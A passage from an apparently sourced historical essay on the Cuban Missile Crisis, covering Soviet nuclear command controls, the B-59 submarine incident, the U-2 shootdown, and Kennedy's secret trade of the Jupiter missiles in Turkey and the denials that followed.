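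The next day, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) sent Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, a ban that covered every kind of nuclear weapon on the island. "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow, he wrote. The National Security Archive takes the telegram as indirect evidence that commanders in Cuba had believed they could use the tactical weapons. The word "confirm" suggests that a ban was already in force, and Malinovsky had excluded nuclear weapons on the 22nd, but he probably would not have repeated himself unless he doubted that everyone had understood.

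### What an invasion would have met

Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of the warheads in Cuba. According to his 1990s memoir, *The War was Averted*, the R-12 warheads were at Bejucal and the Luna warheads were around Managua, both near Havana. The cruise missile warheads were around Santiago de Cuba, in the east, and others were elsewhere. Heat could shorten a warhead's working life, so his men kept the stores below 20°C with household air conditioners and ice from the food trade.

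After Kennedy's speech, Soviet forces in Cuba moved some warheads closer to the most remote units. On the nights of 26 to 28 October they unloaded more cruise missile warheads from the freighter *Aleksandrovsk* and sent them to the troops. By then the Presidium was preparing to give up the long-range missiles, but it still meant to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba.

Three of the four Soviet infantry regiments, those in the west, near Havana and in central Cuba, had Luna rockets. A cruise missile regiment in the west covered the northern coast. In the east, troops with nuclear cruise missiles stood within fifteen miles of Guantánamo and could have destroyed the base in minutes, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). McNamara had told Kennedy that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" in Cuba.

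The Pentagon estimated that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties, not counting any from nuclear weapons. American analysts had seen the Luna launchers in photographs and knew their rockets could carry conventional or nuclear warheads. On 26 October McCone showed Kennedy one of these photographs and mentioned the possibility of tactical nuclear weapons, but military planners discounted it. They also mistook the cruise missiles for Sopka coastal missiles with conventional warheads.

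Beloborodov thought that the Americans had a ten-to-one advantage in conventional forces and that only tactical nuclear weapons could have repelled a massive assault, though he said using them would have been "the beginning of the end". The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would almost certainly have fired them in their first salvo. That seems too confident for the last days of the crisis, when Pliyev had asked for permission, been refused and obeyed. But his obedience before any attack is weaker evidence of what he or his officers would have done under bombardment. Beloborodov remembered the connection with Moscow as reliable, but it had not been tested under bombing.

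### The loss of Major Anderson's U-2

Malinovsky's telegram of 27 October, timed at 16:30, did not mention the anti-aircraft missiles. Less than two hours later, a Soviet unit in eastern Cuba used them to shoot down a U-2, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Malinovsky (1962) reported in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* that two missiles hit the plane at 18:20 Moscow time (11:20 a.m. in Washington).

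He said the troops had fired to stop the Americans from getting photographs. Anderson had flown over the Guantánamo area, where the cruise missiles were. By Kramer's account, Soviet troops had permission to fire only at planes that were attacking. The September orders were looser. They told the air defence units to keep foreign aircraft out of Cuban airspace and left the use of those units to Pliyev. By most accounts, two of Pliyev's deputies could not reach him that morning and themselves gave the order to fire. The Soviets had turned on their radars only around midnight, according to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), and Castro had told his own gunners to fire at low-flying American planes.

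According to Station HYPO, Khrushchev learned of the incident from a Pentagon report. Malinovsky's note to him is timed at 10:45 the next morning, more than sixteen hours after the missiles hit. Khrushchev thought Castro was responsible and complained to him, "Yesterday you shot down one such plane." Castro (1962) quoted this back to him in *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev*. In that letter, Castro did not correct him but defended his anti-aircraft measures, arguing that earlier flights had posed no real danger and that the situation was now quite different.

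On 28 October Malinovsky sent Pliyev another telegram under the same code names. He said Pliyev had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging at the time, and ordered him to start dismantling the R-12s.

### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

Castro had no authority over the nuclear weapons, but he could try to influence Khrushchev, who did. On the night of 26 October, Castro wrote to him that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely air strikes on particular targets and less likely an invasion. If the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them launch a first nuclear strike against the Soviet Union.

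The next passage is the disputed one. In the English text from the JFK Library, an invasion "would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever" in legitimate self-defence. In a milder translation from the Russian archive, Castro (1962), in *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, the moment would be right "for considering the elimination of such a danger". Both versions go on to call the step terrible and say there is no other.

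Khrushchev took this as a proposal that the Soviet Union launch a nuclear strike first. In his reply of 31 October, Castro denied asking the Soviet Union to be the aggressor. He said he had meant that once the Americans invaded Cuba, they would already be at war with the Soviet Union because its troops were there, and it should not wait for them to use nuclear weapons.

Castro was right that he had made the strike conditional on an invasion. But if the Americans had invaded with conventional weapons alone, a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States would have been the first use of nuclear weapons in the war, so Khrushchev's reading was fair on that point. Even in the milder translation, Castro is recommending the strike, because he says there is no other recourse.

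The letter shows how far the two allies' interests had diverged. An invasion would probably have destroyed Castro's government whatever Moscow did, but Khrushchev still had the Soviet Union to lose. Kramer thinks Castro had come to believe that the Soviet Union would risk its own destruction to defend Cuba.

### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. They ran on diesel engines and batteries, had to come up regularly to recharge, and were not designed for tropical waters. One submariner, Anatoly Andreyev, described the heat, rashes, lack of fresh water and severe weight loss in a diary written as a letter to his wife.

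On 24 October the US Navy announced that it would signal submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges. The State Department passed the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine captains later said they never received it. Peace News, which compared the witnesses' accounts, writes that B-59 did get the message before it dived on the 25th. The charges could still sound like an attack. Some American sailors packed hand grenades into cardboard tubes so that the grenades would explode deep underwater, close to the hull. Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team, compared the noise to sitting in an oil drum while someone hit it with a sledgehammer.

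By the evening of 27 October, the submarine B-59's batteries were nearly flat, and American ships had surrounded it. Orlov said that while the submarine was still under water, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that the war might already have begun, and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was also on board, did the most to calm Savitsky, who then agreed to surface.

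Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator, also remembered an order to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was under water. Peace News, drawing on Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, describes a second order after it had surfaced. An American plane fired tracer bullets near the submarine and dropped flares. Savitsky, believing he was under attack, rushed below and ordered the torpedo prepared again. The signals officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw an American destroyer signalling an apology and called down to stop the preparations.

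Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, also said the danger arose while Savitsky's submarine was on the surface. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said that the blocked stairway delayed Savitsky himself, and that his order never reached the torpedo officer. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 shells, and said that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed he was at war. He did not mention his own part or the nuclear torpedo.

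Everyone who mentioned the torpedo agreed that Savitsky called for it, but they disagreed about when, how often, and how far the order got. Orlov, Leonenko, Mikhailov and Ketov had not seen the exchange on the conning tower, and Savitsky had died before the story came out. Preparing a torpedo is also not the same as firing it. Peace News says that Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and the political officer, but the National Security Archive's summary of the oral instructions mentions only the captains. There is good evidence that Savitsky came close to arming a nuclear weapon, but whether he would have used it is a guess.

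### The two keys to the Jupiters

Unlike Castro, the Turkish government had a formal share in control. Under the dual key agreement, Turkish officers and the Americans held separate keys, so Turkey could not fire alone as long as the Americans at the site kept their key. Most of the Jupiters could launch within minutes, so they must already have had their warheads fitted, unlike the missiles in Cuba. Anyone trying to seize a Jupiter would have had to overcome only the American guards and custodians.

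Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had worried about this before the Jupiters arrived, because the United States already kept nuclear bombs and short-range rockets in Turkey. After a tour of NATO storage sites in 1960, its staff warned that the leaders of an army coup might seize a weapon. The staff also claimed that Norstad had twice almost ordered every weapon out of Turkey during that year's coup. Norstad denied it and said that officers had only made a routine review of their evacuation plans. The committee was also uneasy about a Turkish general who had said at a cocktail party that NATO should launch a preemptive war.

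The National Security Archive recounts that in 1961 Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles asked McNamara to ensure that Turkey could not use the Jupiters without American cooperation. McNamara answered that the Pentagon was applying "the best feasible methods of control."

Kennedy was still not satisfied on 22 October 1962, the day the Air Force handed the squadron to Turkish crews. He feared that if the Soviet Union attacked the Jupiters in reply to American action over Cuba, the officers there might fire them under existing war plans. He had the Joint Chiefs tell the American custodians in Turkey and Italy not to allow a launch without his specific authority, even under attack, and to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without it. The Chiefs objected that their standing instructions already covered this, but Kennedy insisted on a new order. He and Malinovsky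 sent very similar instructions to their forces abroad within a week of each other.

Such an order works only if people obey it, but an electronic lock, which American engineers called a permissive action link, keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Without the code, neither a mutinous crew nor an American officer can set off the warhead. In June 1962, Kennedy had approved these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO, but the programme had barely begun when the crisis started.

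Kramer argues that Soviet leaders also concluded they needed technical devices as well as strict procedures, above all for weapons abroad. Under agreements made in the 1960s, they stored warheads in Eastern European bunkers that even the host states' senior officers could not enter.

### How much depended on luck

McNamara came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world", according to Peace News.

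Judging by the Soviet records, the leaders deserve more credit. On 23 October the Presidium ordered most of the ships still heading to Cuba to turn back. On the 27th Khrushchev told his colleagues "that we should not be obstinate", according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962). He proposed to remove the missiles and hoped the Americans would close their bases in Turkey and Pakistan in return. He thought an American attack unlikely, though he could not rule it out. The Presidium arranged for Moscow radio to broadcast his letter to Kennedy at 5 p.m., 80 minutes before the missiles hit Anderson's plane. Khrushchev was therefore offering to withdraw before the loss of the U-2 or the B-59 incident could have frightened him into it.

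Kennedy also held back after Anderson's death, although his advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States should bomb any anti-aircraft site that shot down a U-2. That evening his brother made the secret offer about the Jupiters.

The controls on nuclear weapons in Cuba also worked, which Kramer credits to the procedures. Pliyev asked for more authority and accepted the refusal. The two worst incidents involved the anti-aircraft missiles and the submarines' torpedoes, whose use Moscow had left to officers on the spot. American forces ran a similar risk that day, when fighters carrying nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles took off in Alaska to protect the U-2 that had strayed over Siberia.

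The leaders' caution explains why neither ordered an attack, but it doesn't explain the outcome on B-59, because neither knew what was happening there. That outcome depended on Savitsky's temper, on Arkhipov being aboard that submarine rather than one of the other three, and perhaps on a man getting stuck in a conning tower. If Savitsky had fired, Kennedy might have been as patient as he was over the U-2, but a nuclear explosion among American warships would have made that far harder.

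Khrushchev's willingness to settle also had limits. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) records him saying on 28 October, first, that he had already ordered retaliation if the Americans attacked and, second, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles. The notes do not specify which weapons would be used to retaliate.

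## How the missiles in Turkey were traded for those in Cuba

When Khrushchev told the Presidium on 28 October that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy had already secretly promised to remove the ones in Turkey. American officials had been discussing such a trade since the second day of the crisis.

### The idea of a trade before 27 October

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, was the first to urge the trade. On 16 October Kennedy told him about the missiles in Cuba and said the choice seemed to be between bombing them and disabling them some other way. Stevenson asked him to look for a peaceful solution first. In a memorandum the next day, published by the National Security Archive, he advised Kennedy to make clear that "the existence of nuclear missile bases anywhere is negotiable before we start anything".

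On 20 October Stevenson proposed a much broader settlement. As Kornbluh (2022) describes it in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, United Nations forces would watch over a neutral, demilitarized Cuba, the United States would offer to leave its naval base at Guantánamo, and later talks could cover the missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy set the plan aside but left room to discuss the missiles.

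Other officials had the same thought. Bundy and Blight's *October 27, 1962* (1987) contains Bundy's transcripts of Kennedy's tapes of the ExComm debate that day. In them, George Ball recalled thinking the week before that trading away the Jupiters would be easy and advantageous. Vice President Lyndon Johnson said they had been afraid Khrushchev would never offer the trade and would ask for Berlin instead. But nobody in Washington had raised the idea with the Turkish government, because Ball expected the Turks to take it straight to NATO.

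By then the idea was also public. Walter Lippmann, a leading columnist, recommended the exchange in the *Washington Post* on 25 October, and Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian foreign minister, raised it in a speech at about the same time. Llewellyn Thompson, Kennedy's adviser on Soviet affairs, suspected that Khrushchev had taken these proposals as hints from Washington. They may have encouraged him, but he had complained about the Jupiters for so long that he hardly needed the suggestion.

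### Khrushchev's two letters

Khrushchev made two offers within a day. The table gives the terms in his October 26 letter (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962) and in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*.

| | 26 October | 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | private, through the American embassy in Moscow | public, on Moscow radio |
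| The Soviet Union would | declare that its ships bound for Cuba carried no weapons | remove from Cuba the weapons Washington called offensive; promise not to invade Turkey or interfere in its affairs |
| The United States would | recall its fleet; promise not to invade Cuba or support anyone else who might | remove its "analogous means" from Turkey; promise not to invade Cuba or interfere in its affairs |
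| Inspection | none proposed | by representatives of the UN Security Council, if Cuba and Turkey agreed |
| Deadline | none | two or three weeks, a month at most |

In his first letter, Khrushchev did not mention Turkey or offer to remove the missiles. He wrote that after an American promise not to invade, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would disappear", and so would the question of armaments. McNamara reread the letter on the 27th and called it "fluff" that nobody could treat as a contract. A clearer proposal had come from Alexander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official whom the Americans took for a senior intelligence officer. He had asked John Scali, a television reporter, whether Washington would promise not to invade if Moscow withdrew the missiles and never replaced them.

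In the second letter, Khrushchev compared the Soviet missiles in Cuba with the American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy was disturbed by weapons 90 miles from Florida, he wrote, but "Turkey adjoins us; our sentries patrol back and forth and see each other." He also mentioned the American missiles in Britain and Italy, but asked Kennedy to remove only those in Turkey.

Bundy guessed that harder men in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev overnight. The Presidium's notes show that he had proposed the new terms himself.

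### Kennedy against his advisers

Bundy wanted to answer the private letter and ignore the public one. Kennedy thought that was impossible. He said the Jupiters had no military use, and that to anyone at the United Nations, or any other rational man, the offer would "look like a very fair trade". He thought it would be very hard to explain why he had refused it if he then attacked Cuba.

Kennedy's advisers worried about how a trade would affect NATO. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, reported that the ambassador in Ankara called a trade "absolutely anathema" to the Turks. Bundy said the allies would conclude that Washington was trying "to sell our allies for our interests". He thought this view irrational, even crazy, but also "a terribly powerful fact". Douglas Dillon, by now secretary of the treasury, pointed out that Khrushchev had complained about American bases all around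 the Soviet Union, so a trade over Turkey might call all of them into question. Thompson feared that Khrushchev meant to trade planes for planes and technicians for technicians, as well as missiles for missiles. The United States might then lose its whole base in Turkey while Soviet forces stayed in Cuba.

Kennedy accepted that the allies would dislike a trade, but he thought they were comparing it with a continued quarantine, when the real alternative was an attack on Cuba within days. The Soviet Union might then seize West Berlin or strike Turkey. "We all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow," he said, predicting that everyone would then wish he had taken the offer. If the record showed that he could have removed the missiles by a deal, he added later, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

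Kennedy was not ready to accept the offer outright, though, and insisted that work on the missile sites stop first. When Bundy suggested that he could simply act on his conviction, Kennedy answered that he wanted Turkey and NATO to agree and would rather try a total blockade than override them.

Some advisers came closer to his view in the early evening, while he was out of the room. McNamara argued that an attack on Cuba would have to be massive and would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The Soviet Union would probably respond by striking the Jupiters, he said, and NATO would then have to at least hit Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea. He wanted to disable the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba, to give Moscow less reason to strike Turkey.

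Johnson asked why the United States should not trade the Jupiter missiles if it was willing to give them up. Ball, who had earlier warned against even consulting the Turks, now wanted to accept Khrushchev's offer and send Polaris submarines to the Mediterranean. When Bundy asked what would be left of NATO, Ball replied that if the alliance could not survive this, "it isn't that good to us". McCone wanted to trade the Jupiters at once, in a message that also threatened to destroy the anti-aircraft sites.

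### The public reply and the private message

Thompson persuaded Kennedy to try the offer in Khrushchev's first letter before giving up on it. Thompson had been ambassador in Moscow, and Rusk called him "our Russian in the Room", according to the National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson Kremlinologist* (2018). Kennedy was sure that Khrushchev could not drop his demand about the missiles in Turkey after making it in public. Thompson disagreed because he thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion."

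This approach became known as the "Trollope ploy". *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) traces the name to heroines in Anthony Trollope's novels who take an ambiguous gesture for a proposal of marriage. According to the History News Network, participants and historians have credited the ploy to Thompson, Bundy, Robert Kennedy and Edwin Martin. The transcript fits the view that several people arrived at it gradually. Bundy was already suggesting it in the first minutes, and Martin proposed a reply that would amount to "thank you, yes".

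In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), Kennedy listed the "key elements" of Khrushchev's proposals as he understood them. First, the Soviet Union would remove its weapons under United Nations supervision, which Khrushchev had not said in that letter. In return, Washington would end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba, but only after the United Nations had set up adequate arrangements. Kennedy did not name Turkey, but he offered to consider with his allies any proposals about NATO and its Soviet counterpart, the Warsaw Pact. He warned that tying Cuba to wider questions of European security would make the crisis worse.

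Kennedy sent his answer about Turkey by word of mouth. After the afternoon's debate he called a few advisers into his office. Bundy's memoir, excerpted by the National Security Archive, names nine people at this meeting, including the president and his brother. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin there could be no deal over the Jupiters, but that the president was determined to remove them once the crisis was over. The others agreed at once, and also agreed to tell nobody outside the room. The assurance would be void if Moscow ever referred to it.

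Johnson, McCone, Dillon and General Taylor were not among the nine. When the full ExComm met again at 9 p.m., its members kept debating what to tell NATO about a trade that Robert Kennedy had just discussed with the Soviet ambassador. Robert Kennedy advised them to keep quiet about Turkey for another day.

### Two records of one conversation

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. Dobrynin reported the meeting to Moscow that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy wrote his account, *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), three days later.

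The accounts of Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin agree on the outline. Kennedy spoke of the lost U-2, said that American planes would fire back if attacked again, and asked for an answer by the next day. He also described the terms of the president's letter. Dobrynin then asked about the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy explained that the matter involved NATO and mentioned a period of four or five months.

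The records differ on what Robert Kennedy promised. According to Dobrynin, he said that if Turkey was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. The president was ready to agree with Khrushchev on it, Robert Kennedy said, but needed four to five months to go through NATO's procedures. The president could not say anything publicly, because announcing the withdrawal now "would seriously tear apart NATO", and only two or three other people in Washington knew.

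Robert Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin "there could be no quid pro quo", because the decision was NATO's and NATO could not make it under a Soviet threat. In the next sentence, which someone crossed out by hand, he wrote that he had also said he was sure these matters could be "resolved satisfactorily" if four or five months passed.

Dobrynin's version of the promise is more believable than Robert Kennedy's. Dobrynin wrote within hours, for superiors who would act on what he told them, while Kennedy wrote on 30 October, the day he was trying to keep any bargain off paper. The crossed-out sentence also supports Dobrynin on the timetable. Even Kennedy's version, which denies a trade, describes one in practice, because in it the United States promises to remove its missiles a few months after the Soviet Union removes its own.

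Robert Kennedy's and Dobrynin's accounts of their conversation also disagree about the threat. Kennedy wrote that if the Soviet Union did not remove the bases in Cuba, "we would remove them", and that there would be dead Russians as well as dead Americans. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin this was "not an ultimatum" but "just a statement of fact". Dobrynin reported a gentler message, that the president would bomb the bases only in an extreme case, expected the Soviet Union to retaliate in Europe, and wanted to avoid a war that would kill millions. He also reported that the call for an answer by Sunday was "a request, and not an ultimatum".

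Dobrynin had a reason to soften what he heard on this point, since Khrushchev would find it easier to agree to a request than to a demand. Dobrynin described Robert Kennedy as more upset than he had ever seen him, and quoted him as saying that some generals were "itching for a fight". In his memoirs Khrushchev turned this into a warning that the American army might overthrow the president, but Dobrynin's report contained no such warning.

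### Rusk's reserve plan

Kennedy may have been ready to go further if Khrushchev had refused. In March 1987 Rusk disclosed in a letter to a conference of historians and former officials that Kennedy had approved a fallback that night. The Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* quotes the letter. Rusk telephoned Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, and dictated a statement for U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general, to make as his own. U Thant would propose removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy could then accept a neutral party's proposal for a public trade instead of giving in to a Soviet demand. Cordier was to give U Thant the text only if Rusk told him to, and Rusk never did.

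According to Rusk, only he, Kennedy and Cordier knew of the plan. Cordier had died in 1975, so the story rests on Rusk's memory after 25 years. Ball said that everyone at the conference was astonished, including several of Kennedy's closest advisers. But the plan fits what Kennedy said on the tapes, where he repeatedly mentioned how reasonable a trade would look.

It is less certain that Kennedy would have used it. Rusk called it one of several options and said that Kennedy might have tightened the blockade first. In 1980 Bernstein had concluded that the documents could not settle whether Kennedy would have accepted a public trade or invaded Cuba. Kennedy never had to choose, but Rusk's letter makes a public trade look likelier.

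### What moved Khrushchev

Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance at 9 a.m. Washington time on 28 October, about thirteen hours after Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin. Khrushchev said he had ordered the weapons dismantled, crated and returned to the Soviet Union, but he did not mention Turkey. President Kennedy replied before the official text reached him, as he explained in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). When Dobrynin delivered the news to Robert Kennedy, Kennedy called it "a great relief" and said he would finally be able to see his children, according to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962).

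The promise about Turkey came before the retreat but may not have produced it. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, historians who worked with the Presidium's records, concluded that Khrushchev had argued for accepting Kennedy's terms before he learned what Dobrynin had reported. He could have done so because Kennedy had released his letter to the press, and its terms did not depend on the secret message. Khrushchev had also been ready to withdraw on the 27th, before Robert Kennedy promised anything.

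The main evidence on the other side is a confidential letter that Khrushchev also wrote on the 28th, published as *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). In it he told Kennedy that his own public proposals "took into account the fact that you had agreed" to settle the matter of the Turkish bases. He must therefore have known of the promise before he finished the public message. This does not prove that the promise changed his mind, and he had a motive for linking it to his proposals, since doing so made it harder for Kennedy to back out.

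Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, political scientists whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints, think the combination of threat and concession may have worked where threats alone would have failed. The concession gave Khrushchev something to gain, and Robert Kennedy's frankness made retreat less humiliating. Their view is hard to test, because Khrushchev learned of the promise and of Robert Kennedy's warning from the same cable. The promise probably made it easier for him to finish a retreat he had already begun.

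Khrushchev still had good reasons to value the promise. He had protested on the 27th that putting missiles next to the Soviet Union was inconsistent with recognizing the two powers as equals, and Kennedy had now quietly conceded the point. Sorensen later said Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev something he could tell the Presidium. Khrushchev also hoped the private channel would help with other disputes. In his memoirs he called the promise "symbolic" because the missiles were already obsolete. He also remembered it as covering Italy, though Dobrynin had reported only Turkey.

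### A promise without paper

Khrushchev wanted the promise in writing. Dobrynin brought Khrushchev's confidential letter on the evening of 29 October to Robert Kennedy, who read it twice and gave it back the next afternoon.

Both men again wrote accounts. According to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed on the president's behalf that the United States would carry out the understanding about the Turkish bases on the agreed timetable. But the Kennedys would not exchange letters about it, even confidential ones. Robert Kennedy said that nobody could know when such a letter might surface, and that it "could cause irreparable harm to my political career in the future". As a precedent, he cited the president's oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand earlier that year, which the president had kept.

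In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he had called the letter misleading and repeated that there could never be a deal. He also wrote that he had told Dobrynin he expected a satisfactory solution with NATO "within the next four or five months". When Dobrynin said Moscow would never publish the correspondence, Kennedy replied that Moscow had also said it would never put missiles in Cuba.

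Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions. He reasoned that refusing would only weaken the assurance he had just heard. His government now had to rely on Robert Kennedy's word and would have no document to produce if the Americans broke it.

### The false account

Kennedy began misleading people within hours of the broadcast. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes his recorded telephone calls to three former presidents. He told Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" over Turkey. He told Harry Truman, "We rejected that," referring to Khrushchev's demand. He told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to a more reasonable position.

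Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, both close to Kennedy, published the best-known version in the *Saturday Evening Post* in December. They opened with Rusk's remark that the other fellow had blinked. They wrote that only Stevenson had wanted to trade bases, and they quoted an unnamed official as saying "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Stevenson told Ball that the article had done "incalculable damage" at the United Nations, where he was still negotiating the final settlement of the crisis.

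Kennedy wrote to Stevenson that he regretted the fuss and had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis. The denial was false. Bartlett said in an oral history, as Kornbluh relates, that he had shown Kennedy the section on Stevenson before publication and that Kennedy had not objected. The historian Gregg Herken, relying on Alsop's letters and interviews with his family, goes further and says Kennedy pencilled in the Munich line himself. The draft no longer exists. Alsop said he returned it to Kennedy, who had it destroyed. It is safe to say that Kennedy let the attack go ahead, but less certain that he wrote the Munich line.

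Kennedy secretly made the kind of exchange for which his friends were publicly shaming Stevenson. Kornbluh believes that Kennedy had taken Stevenson's advice, but that gives Stevenson a little too much credit. Kennedy had asked in August, before the crisis, how to remove the Jupiters, and on the morning of 27 October Stevenson recommended that he not consider the offer to trade the missiles in Turkey.

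### How the secret came out

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, a year after his assassination. It was the first public sign that he had discussed the Jupiters with Dobrynin, though it kept the phrase "no quid pro quo". Khrushchev's memoirs stated the bargain outright in 1974, but Western readers had only his word for it. By 1980 Bernstein could show from American documents that Kennedy had made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the missiles.

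The former officials took longer to acknowledge the trade. In his notes to the 1987 transcript, Blight still presented Robert Kennedy's message as confirmation that the Jupiters were irrelevant to the settlement. Bundy, who made the transcript, knew this was wrong. A year later he revealed the agreement in his memoir and admitted, "We denied in every forum that there was any deal."

The fullest admission came at a conference in Moscow in January 1989. When Dobrynin pressed him, Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, said he had cut the trade from *Thirteen Days* because it was still secret. Robert Kennedy's diary, on which the book was based, had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal". Kornbluh writes that Dobrynin shared his cable at the same conference, though the full text appeared in English only in 1994.

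Secrecy let Kennedy give up the Jupiters without asking NATO or Turkey, either of which could have delayed him for weeks or refused. It also spared him a public concession ten days before the congressional elections. The secrecy hurt Khrushchev, because he had to withdraw publicly while hiding what he had received in return.

It also left a misleading record. According to *Unsung Mediator*, a study of U Thant's part in the crisis, newspapers praised Thant at the time, but later accounts played down his role and claimed that Kennedy's threats alone had made Moscow back down. Kornbluh argues that this version taught a generation of scholars and policymakers to trust force over negotiation. He names Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* among the books built on incomplete accounts. Yet Bernstein counted Allison among those who had already inferred a private bargain from hints in *Thirteen Days*,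 so careful readers could have suspected one by 1971. The effect on later policy is hard to prove.

Robert Kennedy delivered a deadline and a threat of attack along with the promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, so compromise alone did not end the crisis either. Few people in government knew about both the threat and the promise. If Bundy was right that none of the nine officials who knew of the promise ever told anyone else, Lyndon Johnson became president in November 1963 without knowing that President Kennedy had made the trade Johnson had argued for on 27 October.

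## How the missiles were removed and what the host countries were told

Fidel Castro learned from news reports on 28 October that Khrushchev was taking the missiles out of Cuba. Khrushchev had not consulted him. The Turkish government, now led by İsmet İnönü, knew nothing of the secret promise to remove the Jupiters, and on 29 October it thanked Washington for refusing to trade them. Cuba and Turkey both wanted to keep the missiles that the superpowers now had to remove.

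### Castro's demands and the checks at sea

Castro responded the same day with five demands. The United States was to end its economic embargo, stop trying to subvert his government, stop exiles from raiding Cuba, stop flying over the island and give up its naval base at Guantánamo. He also refused to let United Nations inspectors watch Soviet crews dismantle the missiles. According to the National Security Archive, he would agree only if inspectors could also watch the United States dismantle the exiles' training bases.

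Kennedy had asked for United Nations supervision in his letter of 27 October, but only Castro could allow it on Cuban soil, and he did not. The superpowers checked the withdrawal at sea instead. Soviet ships carried the R-12s on deck, and the crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could photograph and count the missiles at close range. By 9 November all 42 had left Cuba.

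The Americans saw missiles leave but could not be sure that none remained, and they never saw the warheads. According to the National Security Archive, the 36 warheads for the R-12s probably left on the freighter *Aleksandrovsk*, which loaded at Mariel between 30 October and 3 November. On 1 November, Rusk wondered aloud whether the promised withdrawal was "a gigantic hoax" (Coleman 2007, *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*). Rumours of hidden missiles lasted for months. The Joint Chiefs kept preparing to invade in case the settlement collapsed, and their forces reached peak readiness on 15 November.

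### Mikoyan in Havana and the Il-28 bombers

Khrushchev sent Anastas Mikoyan, who had opposed the deployment in May, to repair relations with Castro. Mikoyan arrived in early November and assured the Cubans they would keep every weapon except those Khrushchev had promised to withdraw. The Cubans complained that they had been ready to die in a nuclear war for the socialist camp while Moscow negotiated behind their backs. The National Security Archive recounts that when Mikoyan pressed for some form of inspection, Castro replied that if Moscow found his position unreasonable, it could consider itself free of its obligations and Cuba would resist alone.

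On 8 November Mikoyan proposed gradually handing the remaining weapons over to Cuban troops after Soviet specialists had trained them. Gromyko approved the next day. The weapons included the 98 tactical nuclear warheads, which Kennedy and Khrushchev had not mentioned in their letters. The plan would have made Cuba a nuclear power, and the Soviet Union kept to it for about two weeks.

Meanwhile the United States insisted that the Soviets remove the Il-28 bombers too. Khrushchev had agreed to remove the weapons Kennedy called offensive, which left Washington to decide which weapons counted. Kennedy's government included the Il-28s because they could carry nuclear bombs, but Moscow had promised Castro he could keep them.

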